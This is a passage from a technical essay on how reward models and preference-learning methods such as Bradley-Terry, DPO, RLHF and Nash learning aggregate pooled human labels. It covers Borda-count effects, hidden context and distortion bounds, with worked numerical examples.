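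Shirali and colleagues use a general test for three responses. In any Bradley-Terry model, the probabilities that A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A have the same product as the probabilities of the three opposite results. In this population the two products are 0.123 and 0.071, so no set of scores fits, and collecting more labels will not change that.

### Majority cycles

A single ranking still matches every majority preference in that population, since majorities prefer A to B, B to C and A to C. No single ranking does this for the three equal groups described earlier, who rank the responses ABC, BCA and CAB. Each rater is consistent, but two-thirds majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Social choice theorists, who study how groups combine their members' preferences, call this a Condorcet cycle.

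If every pair is equally common, the fitted Bradley-Terry scores reproduce each response's average win rate against the others, apart from a small correction for a term that keeps the scores finite, as Procaccia and colleagues prove. This property links the scores to a voting rule called the Borda count. Here each response wins two thirds of its labels against one rival and one third against the other, which averages 50 per cent, so all three scores are equal. The model therefore predicts an even split for every pair, although no rater considers any two of the responses equally good. A population indifferent between all three would produce the same scores.

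Liu and colleagues prove that some reward model can match the majority on every pair if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. Matching the majorities is a weaker requirement than matching the percentages. The population that is half indifferent meets this weaker requirement, for example, because the order A, B, C agrees with all three majorities.

They also prove that if at least three raters rank the responses at random, under a model they take from Luce, the probability of at least one cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. In the simplest case of that model, where every ranking is equally likely, three raters ranking three responses produce a cycle with probability 1 in 18, and each new response creates more chances for one.

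This result has limited bearing on the population account. When every ranking is equally likely, the whole population splits evenly on each pair, and equal scores fit it perfectly. The cycles appear only in the majorities of the few raters sampled. The theorem also assumes a distribution of rankings, so it doesn't show how often cycles occur in real preference labels.

### What pooled labels recover when the formula fails

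In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) start from the labels and assume nothing about scores. Any large collection of labels determines, for each pair that appears in it, the probability that one response beats the other. They call these probabilities together the conditional preference distribution. It exists whether the labels came from people who waver, people with fixed tastes or another AI system.

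The Bradley-Terry formula fits exactly when a positive number h can be found for each response such that

$$\frac{P(a \text{ chosen},\, b \text{ rejected})}{P(b \text{ chosen},\, a \text{ rejected})} = \frac{h(a)}{h(b)}$$

for every pair that appears in the data. The score is then the logarithm of h. One way to guarantee this is to draw the chosen and rejected responses independently of each other. Suppose A, B and C make up 50, 30 and 20 per cent of chosen responses and 20, 30 and 50 per cent of rejected ones. Dividing each response's share of the chosen by its share of the rejected gives h values of 2.5, 1 and 0.4. The odds are then 2.5 to 1 for A over B and for B over C, and 6.25 to 1 for A over C, as the formula requires.

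The independence here is between the two responses in a training example, not between how much one rater likes different responses. Pukdee and colleagues note that developers can arrange it by having separate "good" and "bad" generators write the responses. If the chosen response is instead an edited version of the rejected one, the two are closely related and the formula may not fit. If the formula does fit, independent draws could have produced the same probabilities, but the data may have arisen another way.

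When the formula fails, training finds the closest Bradley-Terry model. Pukdee and colleagues show that the loss, with unlimited data, amounts to

$$L = C + \sum_{\{a,b\}} w_{ab}\, \mathrm{KL}\big(P(a \text{ beats } b)\,\|\,\sigma(r(a) - r(b))\big)$$

where C doesn't depend on the scores, w is the share of all comparisons that involve the pair, and KL measures how far the predicted split is from the real one. The model therefore fits common pairs more closely than rare ones. In the population that is half indifferent, the result depends on how often A meets C:

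| Pair | Actual share | Prediction if A and C never meet | Prediction if all pairs are equally common | Prediction if A and C meet ten times as often as each other pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 69% | 69% | 65% | 63% |
| B over C | 69% | 69% | 65% | 63% |
| A over C | 74% | 83% | 78% | 75% |

The raters are the same in all three cases and the number of labels is unlimited, so the predictions change only because the developer chose a different mix of comparisons. If the population followed the Bradley-Terry formula, the mix would not affect the fit, as long as the comparisons connected all three responses.

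Pukdee and colleagues tested this with artificial data. They trained one small network on labels that followed the Bradley-Terry model, and another on labels altered so that no scores could fit them exactly but the best-fitting scores stayed the same. With 131,072 labels, both networks came close to those scores. The average error in the predicted percentages was 2.8 points for the first network and 6.6 points for the second. The gap depends on how they altered the labels, so it doesn't measure how badly the Bradley-Terry model fits real raters.

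Even when the formula holds, the choice of comparisons affects how many labels training needs. Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them on pairs from one of the four, UltraFeedback. Another reward model supplied the test labels, so the scores measure agreement with that model rather than with people. The model trained on SHP scored 78.4 per cent, while those trained on the safety-focused HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF scored 74.0 and 74.8 per cent. SHP's pairs had smaller score gaps on average but better covered the differences that mattered in the test. The model trained on UltraFeedback's own pairs did best, at 82.2 per cent.

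### How the account can be true of a population and of no one in it

The best defence of the population account is that a statement about a population can be true without describing any of its members. A poll can correctly report that 60 per cent of voters support a candidate even if every voter is certain. Similarly, the first goldfish poem can have a 60 per cent chance of winning the next label even if no rater has a 60 per cent chance of choosing it. If a developer knows only that a rater comes from that population, 60 per cent is also the prediction with the lowest expected log loss.

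I think this defence works for the percentages, and the work of Pukdee and colleagues supports it, since their conditional preference distribution exists however the labels arose. The defence doesn't automatically extend to the scores. In the population that is half indifferent, 74 per cent of labels favour A over C, but the gap between their scores depends on which comparisons the developer collected as well as on the raters, and can be 1.60, 1.26 or 1.08.

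The defence also applies only to raters whose earlier choices are unknown. If a rater from that population has just chosen A over C, there is a 66 per cent chance that they belong to the half with opinions, and the probability that they will choose A over B rises from 69 to 75 per cent. If they chose C over A, they are almost certainly indifferent, and the probability that they will choose A over B falls to 51 per cent.

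## Preference as a distribution over responses

The population account predicts how often raters choose one response over another without describing what any of them wants. A different account starts with one rater's wants and represents them as a probability distribution. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, call this the rater's implicit preference distribution and write it p*. It spreads a total probability of 1 over all the possible responses to a prompt, whereas a distribution of utility describes how much a single response might be worth. A rater who compares a and b picks a with probability

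$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{p^*(a)}{p^*(a) + p^*(b)}$$

If p* gives 30 per cent to the first goldfish poem, 20 per cent to the second and 50 per cent to everything else, the rater chooses the first poem over the second 60 per cent of the time.

On this view, training a reward model is density estimation, which means learning a probability distribution from data. The data here are choices between two responses, usually written by a language model, whereas density estimation normally uses samples from the distribution itself.

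### From choices to a distribution

The choice rule is the Bradley-Terry formula in its older notation, with strengths that add up to 1. Dumoulin and colleagues take from cognitive psychology the idea that these strengths form a distribution. In 2007, Sanborn and Griffiths used this idea to draw samples from people's implicit distributions. A participant compares a current item with a new one, and the winner becomes the current item for the next comparison. If participants follow the rule, and the experimenter proposes b after a as often as a after b, the sequence visits each item in proportion to p*. Moves from a to b and from b to a then occur at the same rate, proportional to p*(a)p*(b)/(p*(a) + p*(b)), which keeps the proportions stable.

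Theorem 1 of Dumoulin and colleagues applies the same assumption to reward models. With unlimited labels, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability for every pair equals the rater's:

$$\frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}} = \frac{p^*(a)}{p^*(a) + p^*(b)}$$

Cross-multiplying gives e^(r(a))/p*(a) = e^(r(b))/p*(b). Since this holds for every pair, the ratio is the same for all responses, and the exponentiated reward is proportional to p*. Dividing by the total recovers the distribution itself:

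$$p^*(a) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{\sum_y e^{r(y)}}$$

The theorem assumes that the rater follows the rule and that every possible pair has some chance of appearing in the data.

Dumoulin and colleagues checked the result with a simulated rater whose responses were numbers between −10 and 10. The rater's p* had a narrow peak at −2.5 with 40 per cent of the probability and a wide peak at 2.5 with the other 60 per cent. They drew 32,768 random pairs, simulated the rater's choices and trained a small network on those choices. The network's exponentiated reward, rescaled to a total of 1, closely matched both peaks.

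The theorem doesn't show that real raters have such a distribution in mind. Any finite list of Bradley-Terry scores can be converted into a distribution in the same way, including the scores of football teams, but that doesn't mean a league should pick its champion by lottery. Even if the formula fits the labels, the labels alone can't show that p* describes what a rater wants.

### Length and the wider family of choice rules

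Applying the rule to text is a problem because it can favour a reply just for being short. A language model computes the probability of a text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, the words or word fragments it writes one at a time. If every token has a probability of 0.5, a ten-token reply has a probability of about one in a thousand and a twenty-token reply about one in a million. A rater whose p* worked this way would choose the shorter reply 99.9 per cent of the time.

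Dumoulin and colleagues demonstrated the effect on the One Billion Words corpus, a standard text collection for testing language models. They trained a model only on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens and used its probabilities as a simulated rater's p*. The model almost never generates short sentences, yet the simulated rater chose the shorter sentence in 97 per cent of comparisons between one of 20 tokens or fewer and one of 30 or more.

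Dumoulin and colleagues cite evidence that real raters slightly prefer longer responses, and *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) finds a consistent but modest length-related bias. Reward models may have a stronger bias because standard training can magnify small regularities in the labels, as *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) argues. A p* computed from a reward model's scores could therefore overstate how much raters care about length.

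As a remedy, Dumoulin and colleagues propose raising each response's probability to the power 1/|x|, where |x| is the number of tokens in response x. This gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The ten-token and twenty-token replies both average 0.5 per token, so the rater chooses each half the time. Under the new rule, the rater who prefers long sentences chose the short ones only 5 per cent of the time.

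Both rules belong to a larger family, which the paper calls preference behavior distribution equations:

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \sigma(\Omega(a) - \Omega(b)), \qquad \Omega(x) = f(x)\ln p^*(x) + g(x)$$

The function f, which must be positive, sets how strongly the log-probability of a response counts, and g adds an attraction or aversion that doesn't depend on p*. The original rule has f = 1 and the length-adjusted rule has f = 1/|x|, both with g = 0.

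In Theorem 2, a language model π replaces the reward model, and ln π(x) replaces the rater's ln p*(x) in Ω. If the model and the rater have the same f and g, training ends with π equal to p*. To match the labels, the model's Ω can differ from the rater's only by a constant C, so p*(x) = π(x)e^(C/f(x)). Every p*(x) would be larger than π(x) if C were positive and smaller if C were negative, but both distributions sum to 1, so C must be zero.

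Even after adjusting for length, p* still divides the probability of each kind of response among all the responses of that kind. Suppose a rater gives 60 per cent to rhyming poems and 40 per cent to free verse, and there are 600 equally good rhyming poems but only four free-verse ones, all of the same length. Each rhyming poem gets 0.1 per cent and each free-verse poem gets 10 per cent, so this rater would choose free verse over rhyme 99 per cent of the time. Dumoulin and colleagues consider it unrealistic for a rater to prefer short responses just because fewer of them are possible, and the same objection applies here. Their simulated rater behaves the same way, choosing −2.5 over 2.5 about 73 per cent of the time although most of the probability lies around 2.5.

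### What DPO learns depends on the assumed rater

DPO, which trains a language model directly on labels, also belongs to the family. Its score, β ln(π(x)/π_ref(x)), corresponds to f = β and g = −β ln π_ref(x), where π_ref is the original model.

If the two goldfish poems are the only possible responses and the original model writes the first one 20 per cent of the time, its odds of writing that poem are 1 to 4. The labels favour the first poem by 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1. With β set to 1, DPO multiplies the two odds together to give 3 to 8, so the trained model writes the first poem 27 per cent of the time.

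If the rater follows the original choice rule, p* gives the first poem 60 per cent and DPO has missed it. Dumoulin and colleagues show that training then leads to a product of the original model and the rater's distribution:

$$\pi(x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\, p^*(x)^{1/\beta}$$

If the rater follows DPO's own rule, p* gives the first poem 27 per cent and DPO recovers it exactly. Dumoulin and colleagues suggest that raters might behave like this if, after allowing for basic fluency, they judge only how much a response improves on the original model. The labels and the trained model are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from either which description of the rater is right.

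The second description awkwardly requires β, which the developer chooses, to be a fact about the rater as well. With β at 0.1 and the same labels, the trained model would write the first poem 94 per cent of the time. For that to equal p*, the rater's wants would have to depend on the developer's setting. The first description avoids this problem and treats DPO as a compromise between the original model and the rater. In simulations with β at 1, 4 and 16, Dumoulin and colleagues found that trained models closely followed the product formula. A larger β flattens the rater's contribution and keeps the trained model closer to the original.

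### One rater with two favourites, or two raters with one each

A distribution can have two peaks, so p* can describe someone who loves both iced and hot coffee and dislikes anything in between. Dumoulin and colleagues show that it is a mistake to describe a pair of raters in the same way when one loves iced coffee and the other hot. In their example, a randomly selected rater compares two coffees at random temperatures, and the dataset doesn't record which rater made the choice.

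Some illustrative numbers show what goes wrong. The bottom row of the table converts the scores fitted to the pooled labels into a distribution:

| | Iced | Lukewarm | Hot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Rater 2 | 1% | 9% | 90% |
| Average of the two distributions | 45.5% | 9% | 45.5% |
| Bradley-Terry fit to the pooled labels | 33.5% | 32.9% | 33.5% |

A single rater who held the average distribution would choose iced over lukewarm with probability 0.455/(0.455 + 0.09), or 83 per cent. If each of the two actual raters supplies half the labels, the share is

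$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{0.90}{0.90 + 0.09} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.09} = 50.5\%$$

Rater 2 likes neither drink but finds lukewarm nine times as attractive as iced, so their votes for lukewarm almost cancel rater 1's votes for iced. Hot coffee also beats lukewarm 50.5 per cent of the time and ties with iced.

Bradley-Terry fits these three percentages exactly, with lukewarm scoring only 0.018 below the other two. In the population where half the raters were indifferent, the developer could have noticed a problem from the poor fit. There is no such sign here, yet the resulting distribution gives lukewarm about a third of the probability, while each rater gives it 9 per cent. One rater who hardly cared about temperature would produce the same percentages.

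Dumoulin and colleagues simulated two raters, assigning each one of the two peaks from their earlier experiment. The rater who liked iced coffee supplied 40 per cent of the labels, and the one who liked hot coffee supplied 60 per cent. A model trained as if all the labels came from one rater missed both peaks and instead produced responses between them, corresponding to lukewarm coffee.

This outcome depends partly on the peaks being bell curves, which make a coffee less attractive the further it is from a rater's favourite. The rater who likes hot coffee would choose a coffee halfway between the two peaks over an iced one by about 12,000 to 1. If each rater in the table instead gave 5 per cent to each of the two drinks they disliked, iced would beat lukewarm 72 per cent of the time, and the fitted distribution would put only 16 per cent on lukewarm. Lukewarm would no longer rival the favourites,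 though its share would still be about three times what either rater gives it.

Dumoulin and colleagues found the same pattern in text. They trained one model on One Billion Words sentences of up to 20 tokens and another on sentences of 30 to 50, and used both as simulated raters with the length-adjusted rule. A third model, trained on sentences of all lengths below 50 tokens, generated 32,768 pairs for the raters to label. In one dataset, they picked one of the two raters at random to label each pair. In the other, a single rater labeled every pair using the average of the two models' distributions.

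The model that learned from the single rater produced mostly short and long sentences, as that rater's distribution requires. The model that learned from two raters wrote medium-length sentences much more often than either rater's own model did. The rater who preferred short sentences had chosen short over medium 95 per cent of the time, and the other had done so 25 per cent of the time, which averages to 60 per cent. For short over long, the rates were 100 and 5 per cent, which average to about 53 per cent, so pooling made two strong and opposite preferences look like near indifference.

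*Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) avoids the mistake by averaging the choice probabilities of several types of rater instead of their distributions. Such a model is harder to fit. Dumoulin and colleagues recovered both coffee raters' preferences without knowing which rater had made each choice, but the same approach failed on the sentences.

### Whether people choose in proportion to a density

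Dumoulin and colleagues call the choice rule a reasonable hypothesis whose truth is an empirical question. Testing it requires measuring p* independently of the choices, because whenever the Bradley-Terry formula fits the choices, a p* inferred from them automatically fits too. Researchers could ask raters to write their own responses and compare these with the responses they choose. But what raters write might not reflect what they prefer to read. For example, someone might write free verse but prefer to read rhyme.

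The relation between how probable a text is and how much people like it provides some indirect evidence. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites a finding that human preference data favours familiar text, which fits the idea that raters choose by something like probability. It also cites findings that human writing doesn't sit at the most probable end of a language model's distribution, and that the quality of generated text falls at both ends of the range. A rater who followed the original rule would favour the more probable text in every comparison. But these studies measured probability under a language model, so they are evidence against treating that model's distribution as a rater's p*, and they leave open whether raters have distributions of their own.

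The rule is easier to test when p* represents what someone believes. In *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami (2025) use Dumoulin and colleagues' reading to learn an expert's beliefs, for example about which settings of a learning algorithm will work well. The expert is asked which of two settings is more likely to succeed. A researcher could also ask the expert for probabilities directly, so the distribution has a meaning apart from the choices. But the tests so far have used simulated experts. They show that the method can recover a distribution when the rule holds, but provide little evidence about whether people follow it.

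Mikkola and colleagues also point out that recovering p exactly requires knowing the kind and scale of the noise in the choices. If the scale is s, a beats b with probability σ((ln p(a) − ln p(b))/s). Given the 60/40 goldfish labels, the first poem is 1.5 times as probable as the second if s is 1, but 2.25 times as probable if s is 2. More labels would not settle which value of s is right. Theorem 1 avoids this ambiguity only because Dumoulin and colleagues set f to 1.

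A developer also cannot find p* by counting which responses win. If rater 1 judges each pair of coffees equally often, iced accounts for 63 per cent of the wins, lukewarm for 33 and hot for 4, whereas their probabilities under p* are 90, 9 and 1 per cent. Wins are spread more evenly than p* because the less preferred drinks still win some comparisons, and lukewarm wins most of those against hot. Mikkola and colleagues derive a correction, which varies from one point to another.

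Some papers use similar words for the distribution of winners. *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (2026) defines "true human preference" as the distribution that generates the preferred responses in a dataset, as an annotator defines it, and says that not all humans share this preference. A model trained perfectly on the winning coffees would give rater 1 lukewarm coffee a third of the time.

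### Sampling from p* or maximising it

If p* describes what a rater wants, a developer could train a language model to write each response with exactly the probability p* assigns to it. Dumoulin and colleagues point out that this makes sense for anyone who thinks p* is the ideal model, but they don't assume that p* would be a good guide to what a model should write.

Ordinary RLHF lies somewhere between sampling and maximising. *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (2023) treats it as one of several methods that choose a target distribution and then approximate it. RLHF's target is proportional to π_ref(x)e^(r(x)/β), the same distribution that DPO reaches. If the original model writes both goldfish poems equally often, a β of 1 reproduces the 60/40 split in the labels and a β of 0.1 gives 98/2. With no penalty, the model always writes the first poem.

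Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, argue for sampling. When 51 per cent of raters prefer one response and 49 per cent the other, a model that simply maximises reward always gives the majority's choice. They think the proportions matter, as they would to a restaurant chain that is deciding between a vegan dish and a spicy meat one. Their method replaces the usual penalty with a bonus for variety, so that training maximises

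$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y) - \ln \pi(y|x)]$$

This equals a constant minus the KL divergence of π from e^r/Σe^r, so the best π is exactly that distribution, regardless of the original model.

Xiao and colleagues require this only for prompts without a single correct answer. If one rater in ten picks the wrong answer to a sum by mistake, the model should not reproduce that mistake. Whether to sample therefore depends on why labels disagree, which p* doesn't record.

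The method also produced poor text when Xiao and colleagues applied it directly to OPT-1.3B, a small language model. The model's perplexity was 2,344, compared with about 7 after standard RLHF. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability per token, and a value that high means the text no longer read like human writing. The likely cause is that almost all possible strings of tokens are gibberish. If a trillion meaningless strings each scored 20 points below one good response, together they would still have 99.95 per cent of the probability. A distribution over all responses therefore depends heavily on scores for text that raters never compare.

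Xiao and colleagues therefore confined the matching to meaningful responses. Compared with standard RLHF, this version reduced the divergence between the language model and the reward model's distribution by 29 per cent on Llama-2-7B and by 41 per cent on OPT-1.3B. The divergence measures only closeness to the reward model's distribution, so a better match also reproduces any flaws in that distribution.

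*Beyond RLHF* (2025) reaches a similar method from a different starting point. It assumes that there is an ideal language model π* and that raters choose a over b with probability π*(a)^γ/(π*(a)^γ + π*(b)^γ). The exponent γ plays the same role as 1/s in the expert's choices. On this assumption, the paper argues, standard RLHF can't reach the ideal even with unlimited labels. If the penalty for moving away from the original model stays fixed, the trained model never gets far from it, and if the penalty shrinks to zero, the trained model collapses onto the top-scoring response. Adding a bonus for variety avoids both problems, and the paper proves that the error then falls in proportion to one over the number of labels.

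The paper justifies its assumption on the grounds that Bradley-Terry is conventional and that the link to π* makes the proofs possible. These reasons explain why the assumption is useful, but they don't show that raters choose this way. The experiments don't test this either. On a summarisation task with GPT-4 as the judge, the bonus for variety raised the win rate against human-written summaries from 72 to 73 per cent for a smaller model and from 82 to 84 per cent for a larger one. These figures show that the method is competitive, but a win rate measures the quality of individual summaries, not whether a model writes them in the right proportions.

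Maximising gives a higher win rate than sampling. If ties count as half a win, a model that always writes the first goldfish poem has a 54 per cent win rate against one that samples 60/40, because they tie when both write the first poem and the first poem wins 60 per cent of the remaining comparisons. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) argues that some form of win rate is the only evaluation grounded in preference data alone. If so, a developer who wants to match p* needs a reason that doesn't come from the labels.

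One possible reason is that the most probable response can be strange. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) observes that the most probable text under a distribution is not a typical sample unless the distribution has very little variety. For a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, although a typical sequence has about 60. A rater with that distribution who followed the original choice rule would prefer 100 heads to any particular sequence with 60 by about 11 million to 1. The rater's samples and choices imply different standards for a good response, so p* can't be a straightforward record of both.

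Sampling offers variety over many requests and still sometimes produces a minority's favourite, but it doesn't increase the share of users who get what they want. If 60 per cent of users want the first goldfish poem and 40 per cent want the second, a model that samples in those proportions satisfies 0.6² + 0.4², or 52 per cent of them, while one that always writes the first satisfies 60 per cent. The same arithmetic applies to one person whose mood changes between requests. To do better than 60 per cent, the model would need information about who is asking or what mood they are in.

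## What one pooled score adds up

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines hidden context as anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the model. When labels are anonymous, this includes the rater's identity and mood. It also includes lapses of attention, and the instructions when a dataset mixes labels for helpfulness with labels for harmlessness. A pooled model must still give each response one score, so training combines the preferences of raters who want different things, using a voting rule called the Borda count.

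In their analysis, a response a has utility u(a, z) in hidden context z. The rater picks the response with the higher utility in that context, or picks at random if the two are equal. Averaging these choices over all contexts gives the share of labels that favour one response over another. The analysis also covers raters who change their minds, because each passing mood counts as a separate context.

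### Why the scores follow the Borda count

Under the Borda count, each voter ranks the candidates and gives each one a point for every rival ranked below it. Siththaranjan and colleagues equivalently define a response's Borda count as its average chance of winning against a response picked at random from the set. They prove that if labels are unlimited and every pair is equally common, the fitted Bradley-Terry scores rank the responses in the same order as their Borda counts.

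The proof starts from the fact that the fitted scores reproduce each response's average win rate, apart from a small correction for the penalty λ that keeps the scores finite. If a's comparison with itself counts as a half, this gives

$$\lambda r(a) + \sum_{c} \sigma(r(a) - r(c)) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \sum_{c \neq a} P(a \text{ beats } c)$$

The right-hand side is a's Borda count times the number of responses. The left-hand side is G(r(a)), where G(t) = λt + Σσ(t − r(c)). G is strictly increasing and is the same function for every response, so a response with a higher Borda count has a higher score.

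Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the Borda count is a response's average percentile in the raters' own rankings. A rater who adores a response can put it no higher than first. They illustrate the consequences with a population in which three responses have these utilities:

| Response | 60% of raters | 30% of raters | 10% of raters | Average utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
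| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 57% |
| B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 60% |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 33% |

A has the highest average utility, and 60 per cent of raters prefer it to each of the others. But B gets the highest score because it beats C 90 per cent of the time. With a negligible penalty, B scores about 0.15 higher than A, so the pooled model predicts that B beats A in 54 per cent of labels instead of the true 40 per cent.

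*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the Borda count as favouring wide acceptability over strong support. B is acceptable to nearly everyone, whereas A divides people. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this may be one reason, besides any deliberate safety training, that chatbots can feel like "the safe average". This is plausible, but the theorem alone can't show how much of a chatbot's blandness comes from the loss and how much from the raters' instructions.

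The order of A and B also depends on which other responses are compared. If developers removed C, A would score higher than B, since it beats B 60 per cent of the time. If they kept C but included three near-identical copies of B, A would again come first, because it would win 60 per cent of its comparisons with each copy, while the copies would win only half of their comparisons with one another. Procaccia and colleagues prove that standard training is sensitive to near-duplicates in this way. They propose giving less weight to responses that resemble many others. This makes the scores stable, but they are still weighted averages of win rates.

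### When the scores match average utility

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda and average utility give the same order if the hidden context adds independent noise to each response's utility, with the same distribution for every response. The proof also requires a mild technical condition, which normal and uniform noise both meet. Raters who make random slips of equal size on every response would satisfy the noise assumption. The three-response population doesn't, because A's utility varies greatly between raters and C's doesn't vary at all.

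In general, no method can recover average utility from comparisons alone. Suppose every rater values response a at 0. In one population, half the raters value b at 3 and half at −1, so b's average utility is 1. In another, half value b at 1 and half at −3, so the average is −1. If raters always choose the response they value more, they split 50/50 in both populations. Any algorithm that uses only the labels gives the same answer for both, and that answer is wrong for at least one of them.

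The argument relies on raters whose choices don't reflect how strongly they feel. Bradley-Terry raters' choices do reveal something about strength, because the probability of choosing a response changes with the utility gap. But Procaccia and colleagues prove that even with two such raters, two responses and unlimited labels, an estimate of the average gap can be wrong by any amount. If both raters choose the first response 60 per cent of the time, the average gap is 0.41. If one chooses it 99.99 per cent of the time and the other 20.01 per cent, the average rate is still 60 per cent, but the average gap is 3.9.

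### The student-aid case

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company whose chatbot helps school students apply to college. The company asks its customers which responses they prefer, and some of the responses mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather read about something else, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less often. This slightly benefits most users but greatly harms the students who need the money.

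The case comes without utilities, but illustrative numbers show how it works. Suppose 80 per cent of raters lose 1 unit from seeing the information and 20 per cent gain 10. Showing it raises average utility by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1, or 1.2 units. If every student follows the Bradley-Terry formula, the share of labels in favour of the information is

$$0.8\,\sigma(-1) + 0.2\,\sigma(10) = 0.8 \times 0.269 + 0.2 \times 1.000 = 41.5\%$$

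The pooled score for showing the information is therefore 0.34 lower than for leaving it out.

Making the grant more valuable would hardly change the share of labels that favour the information. With a gain of 4 units, the information would leave average utility unchanged, and 41.2 per cent of labels would favour it. With a gain of 100 units, it would raise average utility by 19.2, but the share would still be only 41.5 per cent. Low-income students already choose the information almost every time, so a larger gain can hardly change their labels.

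Noisier raters would produce a better result. If every student's choices were ten times as noisy, which is equivalent to dividing all the utilities by ten, the information would be preferred in 52.6 per cent of labels. The sigmoid is nearly straight close to zero, so for small utility gaps the probability changes almost in proportion to the gap, and averaging the probabilities comes close to averaging the utilities.

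Whether average utility should decide the matter is a separate question. Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The Borda count limits how much any one rater can sway the result, which helps against fanatics but is a drawback when a rater needs financial aid.

### Comparing strength between people

Averaging the utilities to get +1.2 treats a unit lost by one student as equal to a unit gained by another. It doesn't require knowing which students are happier overall, because adding a constant to all of one student's utilities leaves the difference between two responses unchanged. But the students' utilities must be in the same units, because doubling those of the high-income students alone would lower the average to +0.4, and tripling them would lower it to −0.4.

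A single label shows only which option a person preferred, not how strongly. *ResponseRank* (2025) explains that strength affects the choice probabilities, since a larger difference in utility pushes them closer to 0 or 1. A developer who uses these probabilities to compare two people's strength of preference has to assume that their choices are equally noisy. A high-income student who chooses the information 27 per cent of the time might lose 1 unit from it and have ordinary noise, or lose 3 units and have three times as much noise. The developer couldn't tell these cases apart from the student's labels, even after a thousand repetitions of the same comparison. If the loss were 3 units, average utility would be higher with the information left out.

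A common noise scale is therefore a psychological claim about how consistently people choose. It also sets how much each person's utility counts in the average, which is partly an ethical claim. With this scale, the model infers that a rater cares little if they choose carelessly and a lot if they choose decisively.

*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) infers the strength of a preference from how long the rater takes to choose. It assumes that a rater accumulates evidence for one response over the other at a rate equal to the difference in utility, so a strong preference tends to produce a quick choice. Response times therefore give the developer information that the labels lack and make it possible to estimate the average difference in utility. But comparing rates between raters still requires a common unit, and a fast reader could appear to have strong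 preferences unless the model accounts for reading speed.

### How much average utility pooling can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, accept the common scale and ask how bad the outcome can get. They give every user utilities between 0 and 1, and assume that each chooses a over b with probability σ(k(u(a) − u(b))), where k is the same for everyone and a larger k means more consistent choices. A training method's distortion is the highest average utility that any permitted language model could achieve, divided by the average utility of the model the method produces. This ratio is taken for the population where it is largest. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that users may get only half of the average utility that was achievable.

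If each user gives one label, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$D = \frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1 + e^{-k}}{1 - e^{-k}}$$

even with unlimited users. If people choose their worst response over their best 1 per cent of the time, k is about 4.6 and D is 2.34. If they do so 10 per cent of the time, D falls to 1.37.

The bound exists because the sigmoid is nonlinear. Suppose k is 4.6, and 2.3 per cent of users value one special response at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining users value the special response at 0 and all the others at 0.01. The small group's strong preference and the large group's weak one cancel out, so the labels for every pair of responses split 50/50. The special response has an average utility of 0.023, compared with 0.0098 for each of the others, but the labels don't distinguish it from them. If users gave several labels each and the developer knew which belonged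 together, a more elaborate method might find it.

Gölz and colleagues compare RLHF and DPO with Nash learning from human feedback, which skips the scores and works from win rates. It looks for a language model that no other permitted model would beat more than half the time. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in their analysis. With k at 4.6, their bounds come to:

| Method | No limit on drift from the original model | With a limit on drift |
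|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | above 2.34, at most 5.50 | can grow exponentially with k, or without bound for some ways of choosing pairs |
| Nash learning | 2.34 | 2.34 |
| Any method, one label per user | at least 2.34 | at least 2.34 |

A limit on drift from the original model hurts RLHF because it can force a choice between responses that the scores rank badly. Suppose 95 per cent of users value response Z at 1, X at 0.22 and Y at 0, while 5 per cent value Y at 1 and both X and Z at 0. X has a higher average value than Y (0.21 against 0.05) and wins about 70 per cent of their direct comparisons. But if Z appears a hundred times as often as X or Y, the scores depend mostly on results against Z. Y beats Z slightly more often than X does (5.9 per cent against 5.1), so Y gets a higher score than X. If the original model almost never writes Z, and the limit on drift keeps it that way, training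 will move the model towards Y, and users will get about a quarter of the achievable utility.

These are worst cases, so we can infer little from them about the loss in a typical population. The example also depends on the developer mostly comparing a response that the model rarely writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open how RLHF would do if the compared responses came from the original model, which is closer to common practice. Their results support Nash learning as a safeguard more than they support the claim that RLHF usually goes badly wrong.

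A system can do well on average and still do badly for one group. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the guarantee to groups of users that the developer specifies beforehand. Its method trains one system that can respond differently depending on which groups a user belongs to. With one label per user, the method achieves the bound D for every group at once, even when groups overlap. Each group's distortion is measured against the best fixed mix of responses for that group. When nearly all members of a group share a favourite response that the drift limit allows, the group's distortion approaches 1.

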